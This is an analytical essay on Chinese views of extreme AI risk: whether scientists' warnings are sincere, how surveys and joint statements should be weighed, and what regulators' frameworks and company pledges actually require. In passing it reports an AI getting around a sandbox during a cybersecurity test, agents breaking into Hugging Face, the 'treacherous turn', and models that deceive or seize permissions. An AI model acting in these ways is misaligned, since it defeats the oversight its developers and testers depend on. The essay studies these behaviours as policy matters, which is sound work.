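Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, write that "some influential minority of Chinese scholars" have expressed concern about existential risk. Wasil and Durgin searched Chinese sources for the term for artificial general intelligence, then added terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized officials, senior academics and people likely to advise the government, and selected statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security. They did not look for experts who dismiss the danger or count how many experts they considered, and they describe their method as neither systematic nor comprehensive.

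Their search can show that some prominent people share this concern, but not how common it is. "Influential" partly reflects the decision to look for influential people, and "minority" is the researchers' judgment, not a measured share, so it could mean 5% of Chinese AI scientists or 40%. Singer and colleagues similarly judge that CnAISDA represents "a minority position" in Chinese AI policy. Their interviews give them a better basis, but they were describing the policy world, where someone may share Yao's fear and still put growth first.

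Lists of Chinese warnings can also make the group look larger than it is, because they often quote the same people, and a quotation repeated in several reports is still only one piece of evidence. The line about a "catastrophic" default result, which Wasil and Durgin attribute to scientists at Peking University, comes from Gao's paper. Zeng's comparison of humans to ants appears in their collection and, in a different version, in MIRI's memo.

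The search did find concern in some less expected places. In 2020 Fang Binxing, a computer scientist known for helping to create China's internet censorship system, discussed AI systems that might harm humans to defend their own "right to survive". He said this would lead to "disasters for humanity". His warning came three years before the first joint statement and suggests that the worry extends beyond academics with close Western ties.

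A proper estimate would need a survey that samples the whole field rather than people who have already spoken out. The wording of the questions would matter as much as the number of replies. People worried about fraud or unemployment would agree that AI "may pose serious risks". Asking for the probability that AI causes human extinction, and by what date, would come much closer to what the IDAIS signers fear. Even then, a survey of researchers would reveal little about what Xi will do, because a small group with access to him could have more influence than a worried majority of researchers.

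### Other reasons for Beijing to talk about AI risk

Chinese leaders might use the language of AI safety because they want a say in global rules. Officials have repeatedly complained that other countries could shut China out of international governance. At the British summit in November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "catastrophic" harm but imposed no new requirements. Sheehan notes that signing secured China a place in the talks whether or not its leaders shared the concern. Singer and colleagues likewise think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions.

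Xi's 2026 speech fits this explanation well. The day before, 29 countries signed an agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to the German broadcaster DW. In the speech, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programs. He used the phrase "always under human control" in the same paragraph in which he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a frequent Beijing complaint about American technology restrictions. A government that wanted allies against those restrictions would have reason to sound responsible about safety.

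But a wish for influence abroad does not easily explain texts written for the Party. In the Third Plenum decision, the Party told Chinese officials what to build, and the Politburo held its study sessions behind closed doors, although it published a summary. If leaders only wanted to impress foreigners, CnAISDA's English-only website would have served them better than such a decision.

A wish to control Chinese companies could explain those domestic texts. A regulator that tests models before release gains power over the industry, whatever it tests for. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina, expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies could offer. In the same forum, Arcesati discussed reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open-source models. She could not tell whether the motive was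 concern about unsafe AI or fear of leaking valuable technology.

The Chinese government's motive for adopting AI safety measures may matter less for American policy than it seems. A government that tests models for dangerous abilities in order to control its companies still finds out whether the models have those abilities. The motive would matter if a safety rule stopped serving the government's pursuit of influence or control, because only leaders who also feared a catastrophe would have a reason to keep it.

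Fear that AI will cause unemployment has had more influence in China than the scientists' warnings about extinction. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan traces this fear from ordinary people to policy experts and, as far as he can tell, to high-level Party officials. It appears in policy documents and state media, and the Party has also begun to worry about the public's anxiety itself. Leaders already understand that unemployment threatens social stability. The scientists' warnings have no comparable public pressure behind them.

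### Why official attention rises and falls

Singer and Sheehan argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) that Chinese AI policy moves back and forth between control and growth, depending on how China's leaders see its economy and technological position. In 2023, with the economy weak after the COVID-19 lockdowns, regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI. In early 2025, the success of DeepSeek's R1 model drew the leadership further toward growth. Yao and his colleagues kept issuing warnings throughout, so the warnings alone cannot explain these changes.

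Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group describes a similar pattern in DigiChina. When Chinese models lagged, decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern. As the models approached the frontier in 2026, Xi began to give safety more prominence in his speeches. Lu leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic", because a country near the frontier also has more to gain from looking like a responsible leader.

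If Lu is right, export controls could make the scientists less influential, because keeping China behind would keep its leaders focused on catching up and make warnings from people like Yao less effective. This is a drawback of Amodei's plan to maintain chip controls while seeking cooperation on safety. It isn't decisive, since the controls may give American safety research more time and Washington something to trade. But if Lu is right, American supporters of the controls can't treat Beijing's impatience with safety rules as proof that it would be just as impatient if China were level with the United States.

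Matt Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) report in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that by late 2026 some influential members of China's AI policy community had privately expressed growing concern about frontier risks and interest in slowing development as one response. They don't name these people, and they stress that the wider community was "in no way embracing" the idea. They describe the general mood as skepticism rather than rejection. Many people doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that his plan could work.

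They also point out that Beijing did not officially attack Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 AI company employees when they raised the possibility of slowing down in June and July. This supports their view that Beijing's harsh response to Amodei in September was mostly about how he treated China. But Beijing did not endorse the earlier appeals either, so its silence is not evidence that it would accept a slowdown on fairer terms.

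Sheehan concluded in 2024 that a binding agreement on frontier AI was a "long shot" but that narrower technical cooperation might be possible. During the Cold War, the United States shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union, because an accident on either side endangered both. As of 2024, Sheehan knew of no equivalent for AI. If researchers developed one, China's leaders could accept it simply because they wanted to keep their own systems under control, even if they did not share Yao's fear of extinction. Xi has said publicly that he wants to keep China's systems under control.

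## What a signature shows about the person who signs

MIRI and most analysts of Chinese AI policy assume that Yao, Zeng and the other signers of the joint statements believe what they signed, while Sam Lyman treats Zeng and Xue as voices for the Chinese state. The signatures alone don't settle this disagreement, because a scientist who wasn't frightened could still sign if it were useful to sound frightened. The better evidence is what Chinese scientists have told Chinese audiences, and how early they began.

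### Speech within limits that the state sets

The best general reason for doubt is that nobody in China can speak freely about AI. In *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, an article for the American legal and security site Lawfare, the human rights researcher Wang (2026) argues that the Chinese debate is quiet because of "control, not consent". In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans, but Wang warns against taking such contentment at face value. Censors have suppressed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or warned of worse creative work.

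Individual critics have fared badly too. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticized facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later warned that a proposed national system of online identities would greatly expand state control. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. At a Halloween parade in Shanghai in 2023, onlookers saw police questioning a man dressed as a surveillance camera, and the public never learned what happened to him.

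Wang writes about public debate in general and does not discuss the joint statements. Wang also concedes that experts may offer advice within political limits, and that people can voice worries about scams or lost jobs in public, especially when they frame them as a matter of responsible governance. Warnings about superintelligence have so far been permitted. Lao works at the same university as Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin, but she criticized the state's use of AI, while they warn about what the technology might do.

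The limits probably do affect what the signers leave out. None of the five Beijing red lines restricts government surveillance, and a Chinese signer who shared Lao's worries would have had good reason not to propose such a red line. So the statements are a poor guide to the full range of these scientists' fears about AI.

However, censorship alone does not make the permitted warnings insincere. If the authorities stopped half of all the scientists who wanted to sign, whatever their motives, there would be half as many signatures, but the same share of signers would be sincere. If the authorities mainly stopped the most alarmed, such as anyone who wanted China to halt its own development, the signatures would understate scientists' fear. Sincerity is doubtful when people can gain by signing even if they are not afraid. Wang gives examples of punishment for criticism, but none of rewards for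 warning about catastrophe.

Such warnings had become safe by 2026, and perhaps welcome. That February, *Superintelligence development* (2026), published in the state-run English-language newspaper China Daily, warned that even small differences between a superintelligent system's goals and human values could have "catastrophic consequences". The newspaper's editors were evidently content for foreigners to read this. A scientist who makes the same point today takes little risk and reveals less about themselves than someone who made it before the state had shown any interest.

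### What the scientists say in Chinese

Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China about AI's risks. The Logogram essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes this remark and collects evidence against it from three senior scientists.

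Zhang Bo, who helped establish AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, told an internet conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only once machines were about as intelligent as humans. "Unexpectedly," he said, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary." He was talking about neural networks that behave unpredictably. At the time, he dismissed the danger that people would use AI to create weapons. He has since warned of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness", by which he probably means something like long-term goals and the ability to plan for them.

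Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. He has said that society should invest as much in responding to AI's risks as in its passion for development, though he doubts that it will. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who proposed the 45-degree line, has often pointed out how little work goes into safety compared with capability.

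Most of the essay's sources are in Chinese and appeared on Chinese platforms. Many are speeches given only to Chinese audiences and never promoted abroad. The essay's writer therefore thinks it unlikely that the scientists are mainly trying to convince foreigners that China is careful. Even if that were their aim, their main effect has been on Chinese public opinion, because many people in China who follow AI casually see these scientists as among the most authoritative voices on how it will affect society.

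Gao Wen gave a similar warning to readers inside the Party. In late 2023 he wrote two articles for newspapers under the Central Party School and the Party's publicity department, in which he mentioned the risk that artificial general intelligence could lead to human extinction. Those newspapers would be an odd place to publish a warning meant to slow America down.

This is strong evidence that the warnings are not a trick aimed at Americans, but weaker evidence that the scientists are sincere, because a scientist who speaks in Chinese may still want to please officials or customers. Zhang Bo, for example, is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells technology for securing AI systems. Its head, Tian Tian, signed two of the IDAIS statements. The essay shows what prominent scientists are willing to tell Chinese audiences, but it is little evidence of what leading signers such as Yao and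 Zeng privately believe.

The writer also offers a rule for interpreting what experts who work under the Party say. Prudent experts don't contradict official policy, and some repeat messages that officials have told them to promote. But when the leadership hasn't settled on a view, scholars have considerable freedom, so their statements give some indication of what they think. By this rule, warnings from before October 2023, when Xi adopted the phrase about keeping AI under human control, deserve more weight than later ones.

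The writer also suspects that some Chinese experts may speak or publish on AI safety largely to join what the essay calls a "global class of farsighted technical visionaries". The writer finds this motive more likely the more recent and less substantive a person's engagement is.

Those two criteria can conflict. Zhou says he has been thinking about artificial general intelligence since 2016, but he began speaking publicly about safety much later. His laboratory, however, does much of China's best work on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, which takes money and staff time. Huang has written about superhuman AI since 2015, but the Beijing Academy of AI has not produced much safety research. A scientist may also want the standing that comes from appearing alongside Hinton and still share his fears.

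### Warnings from before they brought diplomatic credit

Concern about extreme risks became useful to Chinese diplomacy in November 2023, when a Chinese vice minister attended the British AI summit. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment trace that concern back to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s.

Philosophers were also discussing it. In *The Bostrom of China?*, an early issue of a translation newsletter, Ding introduced an essay by Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who regarded superintelligence as an existential risk. Among other measures, Zhao proposed a kind of built-in bomb that would destroy any system that tried to change its own programming. The Beijing red line on self-improvement later addressed the same danger.

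Huang's 2015 article was mostly hopeful. He expected a "super brain" to be less narrow-minded than people and to help humanity overcome its physical limits, but added that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". Someone seeking a reputation for caution would probably have written a gloomier article.

Yao began to mention AI safety in public talks around 2020, according to Sheehan, and spoke about it more often and more urgently from 2023. The increase could reflect sincere alarm, because ChatGPT had just shown how quickly the technology was advancing, or opportunism, because foreign governments had begun to invite Chinese experts to discuss the danger. The talks from around 2020 are better evidence of sincerity, because Yao already had a Turing Award and there were no AI safety summits to be invited to.

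The fullest early warning is *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), whose seven authors included Gao and Huang. It appeared in Chinese in an engineering journal, with funding from a Chinese Academy of Engineering advisory project on strategy for making AI safe and keeping it under China's own control. Its intended readers were therefore probably Chinese engineers and policymakers.

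They identified three sources of danger: nobody can fully explain how a model reaches its results, algorithms and hardware fail, and a system that becomes conscious may escape human control. They also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI obeys people while it is weak and stops once it is strong. If that can happen, good behavior in early tests does not show that a later system will be safe. Three years later, the IDAIS signers drew a red line against deception for a similar reason.

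Liu and colleagues also complained that Chinese universities and companies were focusing more on developing AI than on the safety of artificial general intelligence. This criticism makes the paper look less like propaganda, since a paper meant to advertise Chinese responsibility would be unlikely to include it.

But the paper is weaker evidence of deep conviction. It takes the treacherous turn and several other ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The Logogram writer finds the paper rambling and sometimes confused. For example, it recommends evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate rules and keep the best, as a feasible way to give AI human values, but then says that reproducing the process by which humans acquired their values would be extremely difficult. Gao's name comes last of the seven. The paper does not show who wrote the line about a catastrophic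 default result, but Gao was at least willing to put his name to it.

The 2021 paper concludes that humanity should design a "controlled intelligence explosion", and it does not call for a halt either. Gao's later rejection of a slowdown, which Faisal reported from Hong Kong, is therefore consistent with the paper. He could have believed in the danger both times and thought that better engineering was the answer.

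### An anonymous survey

People have much less incentive to perform when they answer anonymously, because they gain no standing from it. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports a survey that ran from May to July 2021 and received 1,032 valid responses. About 68% of respondents thought strong AI, defined as systems at or above human level, would pose an existential risk to humans, as did 72% of 63 experts with honors from Chinese scientific bodies. Most of these experts already agreed with the central warning of the first joint statement two years before it appeared.

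The survey has serious weaknesses. The researchers distributed the questionnaire on the messaging app WeChat, partly through their own contacts. Zeng was already well known for his interest in the subject, so people with the same interest may have been more likely to answer. Respondents in AI were less convinced of the danger than those in other fields. The question was whether strong AI poses existential risks, not how likely a catastrophe is. A respondent who put the chance at one in a thousand could have said yes, especially since most expected strong AI to be more than a decade away.

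Even so, the survey shows that in 2021 many educated Chinese people would privately acknowledge an existential risk from strong AI. Acknowledging the risk may have little effect on whether people support developing it. About 77% of all respondents, and 79% of the honored experts, thought strong AI should be developed. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% of respondents thought both that strong AI threatened humanity's existence and that it should be developed.

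### Where the scientists disagree

The scientists disagree more than one would expect if the state had told them what to say. Gao and Yao differ over how urgent the danger is. Zhang Bo sees a conflict between intelligence and control, because a machine that obeys completely cannot show initiative. Zhou's 45-degree line is based on the assumption that safety and capability can rise together.

Huang has supported conflicting policies. In a mid-2025 interview he stood by the 2023 letter, which called for a pause, and claimed, implausibly, that it was the reason OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. In the same interview he argued that one should not blunt a spear because it is too sharp, but build a stronger shield. A spokesman with instructions would probably have chosen either a pause or a race to build defenses.

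In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, published by a Tsinghua research center, Dong (2025) is skeptical of the apparent consensus. When Hinton warned the 2025 World AI Conference that AI might threaten humanity's survival, Dong writes, scientists and policymakers from China, the United States and Europe "nodded gravely in response". Dong thinks their apparent agreement hides a "profound paradox". Some signatures may likewise show little more commitment than a polite nod to a famous guest.

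The disagreements make a common script unlikely, but they do not prove that any one person is sincere. They also stay within the limits Wang describes. The scientists argue about timing and remedies, and none of the remarks in the essay or the 2021 paper attacks the Party's own use of AI.

### From the signature to the state: an example with invented numbers

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the scientists are sincere, meaning that they fear a catastrophe. The reader also thinks the scientists are three times as likely to sign if they are sincere as if they are not, for example 60% against 20%, so the likelihood ratio is 3. These numbers are invented for illustration.

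Imagine 100 possible cases. The scientists are sincere in 30 of them and sign in 18 of those. They are insincere in the other 70 and sign in 14. Once the reader sees the signatures, only these 32 cases remain, and the scientists are sincere in 18 of them:

18 ÷ (18 + 14) = 56%

The signatures have therefore raised the reader's belief in sincerity from 30% to about 56%. Now suppose the Chinese state would hold back its AI development with a probability of 25% if the scientists are sincere and 15% if they are not. The second figure is above zero because Beijing might hold back for other reasons, such as control over its companies. The chance of state restraint is an average of the two, weighted by how likely the scientists are to be sincere:

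- Before the signatures: 0.30 × 25% + 0.70 × 15% = 18%
- After the signatures: 0.56 × 25% + 0.44 × 15% = about 21%

Belief in the scientists' sincerity has risen by 26 percentage points, but the estimated probability of state restraint has risen by less than three, because restraint is only ten points more likely if the scientists are sincere than if they are not. Even proof that every signer was sincere would raise the estimate only to 25%. As evidence of state restraint, the signatures have a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, not 3.

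The first step depends on how readily an insincere scientist would sign. If signing brought invitations abroad and official approval, perhaps 50% of insincere scientists would do it instead of 20%. The signatures would then raise the probability of sincerity only from 30% to 34%, which is why the talks and papers from before 2023 matter. Further signatures aren't fully independent evidence, since colleagues who admire Yao may sign partly because he did.

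The example also assumes that signatures are evidence about the state only insofar as they show what the scientists sincerely believe. If officials approved a statement because they shared the fears it expresses, it would also be direct evidence about the state. But as Bill Drexel pointed out, officials could also approve a statement for tactical reasons.

The second step would be stronger if scientists' sincerity had more effect on what the state does. If the chance of restraint were 60% when they are sincere and still 15% when they are not, the same signatures would raise the estimate from 28.5% to about 40%. Evidence that leaders listen to frightened scientists would justify a larger gap between those two chances. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at that July's World AI Conference that AI able to improve itself could escape control, according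 to Concordia AI. If Zheng said the same to the Politburo, its members heard the warning from an expert chosen to brief them, but the public warning does not show that this happened.

Other evidence suggests a small gap. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence but ranked it a medium-to-low governance priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The survey responses from people who feared strong AI but still wanted it built suggest the same.

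The gap would widen if worried scientists gained formal power that CnAISDA does not appear to have, such as the right to delay the release of a model that failed their tests. Beijing could also give direct evidence of restraint, whatever Yao believes, by keeping a promise that slowed its own companies down.

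## Whether Chinese regulators and companies act on the same risks

Chinese regulators and AI companies have both made written promises about AI safety, and by late 2026 they had taken enough action to compare with those promises. The ambiguity of anquan makes the comparison harder, because a company that promises a safe model may mean one that won't help users make pathogens or one that avoids politically sensitive statements, such as those about Taiwan's democracy.

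### A safety test that puts politics first

In July 2025 China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, examined safety standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China had released that March. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language their service supports, and update it at least once a month. The questions check for 31 risks. Some of these match international standards, but the list starts with violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity and social stability".

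An organization that helped draft the standard also worked on sample questions that show what counts as a violation. The questions imply that advocating human rights can threaten state power, that academic research or public art can be terrorism, and that unfavorable foreign opinion of China can endanger national security.

China Media Project then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and replied that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's model named some programs but also promoted the government's own. Zhipu's model, asked about Taiwan, denied that any "democratization process" existed there. Zhipu's chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines the year before, so the same company followed the Party's line on politics and backed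 a warning of catastrophe.

Ten of the 17 companies that signed a safety pledge in December 2024 had contributed to the standard, as had two scientists who co-authored a paper on international AI safety with Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. No company can legally launch a model in China without filing it with the regulator and passing these standards, so every developer has a reason to help write them, whatever else it worries about. China Media Project therefore goes too far when it infers that the standard is probably a fair guide to what the companies meant by "safety" in the pledge. The chatbots' answers show that political training works, but they don't show whether the same companies check if their models would help with weapons.

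The analysis is stronger on which dangers count as catastrophic. It cites the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who includes AI that helps authoritarian governments manipulate information and shape public opinion. By that definition, the compulsory standard adds to a catastrophic risk. But the Beijing signers left this danger off their list, so a company can censor its chatbot without crossing any of their red lines.

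### The companies' pledge of December 2024

The pledge is closer to what the scientists signed. Seventeen companies made it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares it with the Seoul Commitments, voluntary promises that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers had made at a summit that May. Singer found similar and sometimes identical language. In both texts, companies promise to attack their own models in search of severe threats (red-teaming), to be open about what their most advanced models can and cannot do, and to make parts of their organization responsible for safety. Singer called this a "surprising consensus". Zhipu was the only Chinese developer of frontier models to sign in Seoul, although the organizers had approached others.

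But the Chinese pledge leaves out the part of the Seoul text that most resembles the Beijing statement, in which companies agreed to identify red lines for frontier risks and to say what they would do if a model reached them. The Chinese pledge has more on securing data and infrastructure, and it asks for appropriate safety measures in open-source projects. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI. The pledge therefore sets no threshold at which a company should stop, even if it discovers that its model helps people design pathogens.

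The pledge is voluntary, but voluntary texts in China can become the starting point for law. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry, announced the pledge, and an industry alliance under the ministry's guidance led the work. In 2019 and 2020, working groups from the same alliance made recommendations that became the basis for national rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Both sets of rules had an advantage that a limit on dangerous abilities would lack, because they deal with information, which the state already wanted to control.

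Singer and China Media Project disagree less than they appear to, because Singer describes companies' pledges and China Media Project describes the requirements they must meet before selling anything. A company with a small safety team would sensibly do the compulsory tests first, and in 2025 politics ranked first in those tests.

### Which measures touch the red lines

By late 2026 Chinese regulators were writing about many of the scientists' concerns, though mostly in documents that do not bind companies.

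| Measure | Binding on companies? | Closest Beijing red lines |
|---|---|---|
| Filing and content tests before launch | Yes | None directly |
| Safety pledge, December 2024 | No, but it has the industry ministry's backing | No threshold for any of them |
| Risk framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | No | Frontier risks in general |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Guidelines, though worded as requirements | Power seeking |
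| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | No, but regulators can judge companies by it | Self-improvement, power seeking, cyberattacks, deception |

The framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia has the closest ties to the signers. Concordia's head and two of the laboratory's researchers signed the Shanghai statement. But neither organization is a regulator, so companies don't have to follow the framework.

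TC260's framework is more official. The committee has published a new version every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how the framework's treatment of loss of control has changed. In the 2024 version, the committee said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The Beijing red lines, which the scientists had presented to Chinese officials six months earlier, also cover replication and power seeking. But Gao, Huang and their co-authors had described similar dangers in 2021, so the timing is weak evidence that the joint statement influenced the committee.

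The 2025 version of the framework added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a new principle of preventing loss of control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing official concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that the framework aimed to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity (China Daily, 2025). Anquan may refer to all three, since Wang puts them under one heading.

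MIRI's memo quotes the warnings about self-improvement and deception in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) without indicating where in the document they appear. The committee classes such deception and taking system permissions without authorization as built-in faults of AI models, like hallucinations. It also describes agents that form an intention to attack a network while carrying out a legitimate task, and then attack it on their own. The committee treated loss of control as a future scenario in 2024, but by 2026 it was treating some warning signs of it as faults for engineers to fix.

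However, the sentence that calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risk also makes promoting innovation the first priority. The committee's list of safety risks includes other countries' use of export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, so talks on everything in the framework would include American trade policy.

The framework is non-binding guidance. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. A company that ignores the passages on deception therefore breaks no law, but it may have trouble with regulators who judge it by the framework.

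According to The Straits Times, the May 2026 guidelines on agents require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by their agents, and list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Chinese standards let developers hire outside assessors, but China, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies.

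China's main advantage is its compulsory system for checking models. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) describes Chinese AI regulation as the most extensive and detailed in the world, with mandatory registration and testing of models. It began with control of information and later spread to labels for AI-generated content, companion chatbots and, more recently, agents. Because regulators already require every developer to take a test, they could add questions about pathogens or deception without building a new system. But Sheehan also finds that these rules did not dramatically slow innovation. They therefore show that Beijing will regulate when the sacrifice is small, but provide little evidence of whether it would accept a limit that held back much of China's progress.

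Brian Tse also cited the removal of noncompliant products from the market. These removals show that the state can force a company to withdraw a product. They would be evidence of action on catastrophic risk only if the products had dangerous capabilities, and the mandatory rules have mostly concerned content.

### What companies test and publish

Chinese research on frontier AI safety is growing quickly. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 papers in April 2026, up nearly 60% from about 36 in June 2025. This continues the rise since 2023 that Nathan Labenz described, although comparing two single months can mislead. The research groups are concentrated in universities, so the papers are better evidence about academics, who make up most of the Chinese signers, than about the companies that build the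 models. The papers do supply methods to make the red lines testable, which the Beijing signers asked for.

Companies publish much less. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models, and only nine had one at or before launch. They found no safety disclosure for 813.

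These figures probably make the companies look worse than they are. The count goes back to the year before ChatGPT and treats every release alike. A company that released 40 versions of a model and published tests only for the most powerful one would score 2.5%, although it had tested the version that mattered most. Companies may also have run tests without publishing them, which may make their models safer but gives foreign governments no reason to believe that they are. Concordia's count avoids some of these problems by looking at developers over a single year, but it still found that only five of the ten leading Chinese developers reported safety results with any release (Thorbecke 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*).

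DeepSeek went further in November 2026. It commissioned an outside evaluation of one of its models, which Concordia published as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings, and the fee did not depend on the results. This is a notable step for a company absent from the first four IDAIS lists. But the evaluation was voluntary, and Concordia has a commercial interest in attracting more such customers. If "0813" in the model's name means August 13, the results came out about three months after the model.

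Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, co-authored a recent paper warning that the behavior of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairs, was less sure that Chinese developers had met such dangers. He said they "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks". Chinese models may already be advanced enough to show these risks. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the limits of a sandbox, a closed testing environment, during a cybersecurity test. The Straits Times identifies the sandbox as the British AI Security Institute's.

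The sharpest conflict between a signed commitment and a company's plans is over AI self-improvement. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing red line against self-improvement without human approval. Zhipu's plan may not cross that line, because its engineers could approve each round of training, but the company is now pursuing an ability that its chief executive agreed to restrict.

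### The open release of strong models

Many of China's best models are open-weight, which makes every red line harder to enforce because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. TC260 acknowledges that users can weaken or remove an open model's safeguards, and that developers cannot repair every copy when they find a fault. The committee also criticizes closed models because outsiders cannot easily inspect their safeguards.

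Supporters of open release have a good example from cybersecurity. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform analyzed the attack with an open model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. Business Report's *The US and China diverge*, which summarizes a New York Times article, says such incidents have strengthened the case in China for open models as a defense.

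The case is weaker for biology, because nobody can repair people's immune systems the way a company can repair its software within days of learning about a flaw. The London signers' proposal to filter training data would reduce this danger and, unlike a ban, let companies continue to release their models. A Chinese developer could adopt it without waiting for the US government to act.

### The calls to slow down in September 2026

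On Monday, 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, two parts of the Chinese state made statements that are hard to reconcile. The foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to People's Daily's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The government also issued Framework 3.0 at a cybersecurity event in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In it, the government warned that AI's progress might exceed human control, which is close to the fear that Guo was dismissing.

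TC260 can hardly have written a long bilingual document over a weekend, so the framework was not a reply to Amodei. That makes it better evidence of what worries Chinese regulators without American prompting. Thorbecke thinks the English version was clearly meant for Western readers. Some of it may have been, but the detailed instructions on managing agents' permissions and memory seem unlikely to have been written to impress foreigners.

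CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), another version of the Reuters report, offers a way to reconcile the two. It says Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. A government with that belief would write rules against deception and self-improvement and still regard talk of extinction as exaggerated. It would disagree with Yao and his co-signers about whether anyone knows how to keep very advanced systems under control.

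Beijing also fears American AI. The day before Guo spoke, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security in general. This fear gives China reason to build defenses and catch up, which makes a unilateral slowdown less likely. A joint slowdown might still appeal to Beijing because it would also hold back the American models that worry Chen.

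Sheehan and Zhuang found that editorials in Global Times and China Daily accused American companies of using China as an excuse for export controls, enormous spending and regulations that would shut out smaller competitors. The editorials said little about whether AI development should slow down. The two researchers write that when someone combines a policy proposal with an attack on the Party, the Party will always answer the attack. Business and technology media were calmer, and much of their coverage simply set out what each American executive wanted.

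In the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) argued that declaring a winner would not make the shared risks of AI disappear. Western supporters of a treaty might make the same argument. The article was meant to criticize Washington, and a newspaper gives up nothing by calling for cooperation. But it shows that official media could reject both Amodei's plan and the idea of a race in the same week.

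Beijing's rejection of Amodei's terms in September therefore does not show that it would reject equal ones. But a government eager for restraint might have made a counteroffer, and Beijing did not. In July, Euronews (2026) had already described the World AI Cooperation Organization as China's alternative to joining a Western-led slowdown.

### American practice by the same standard

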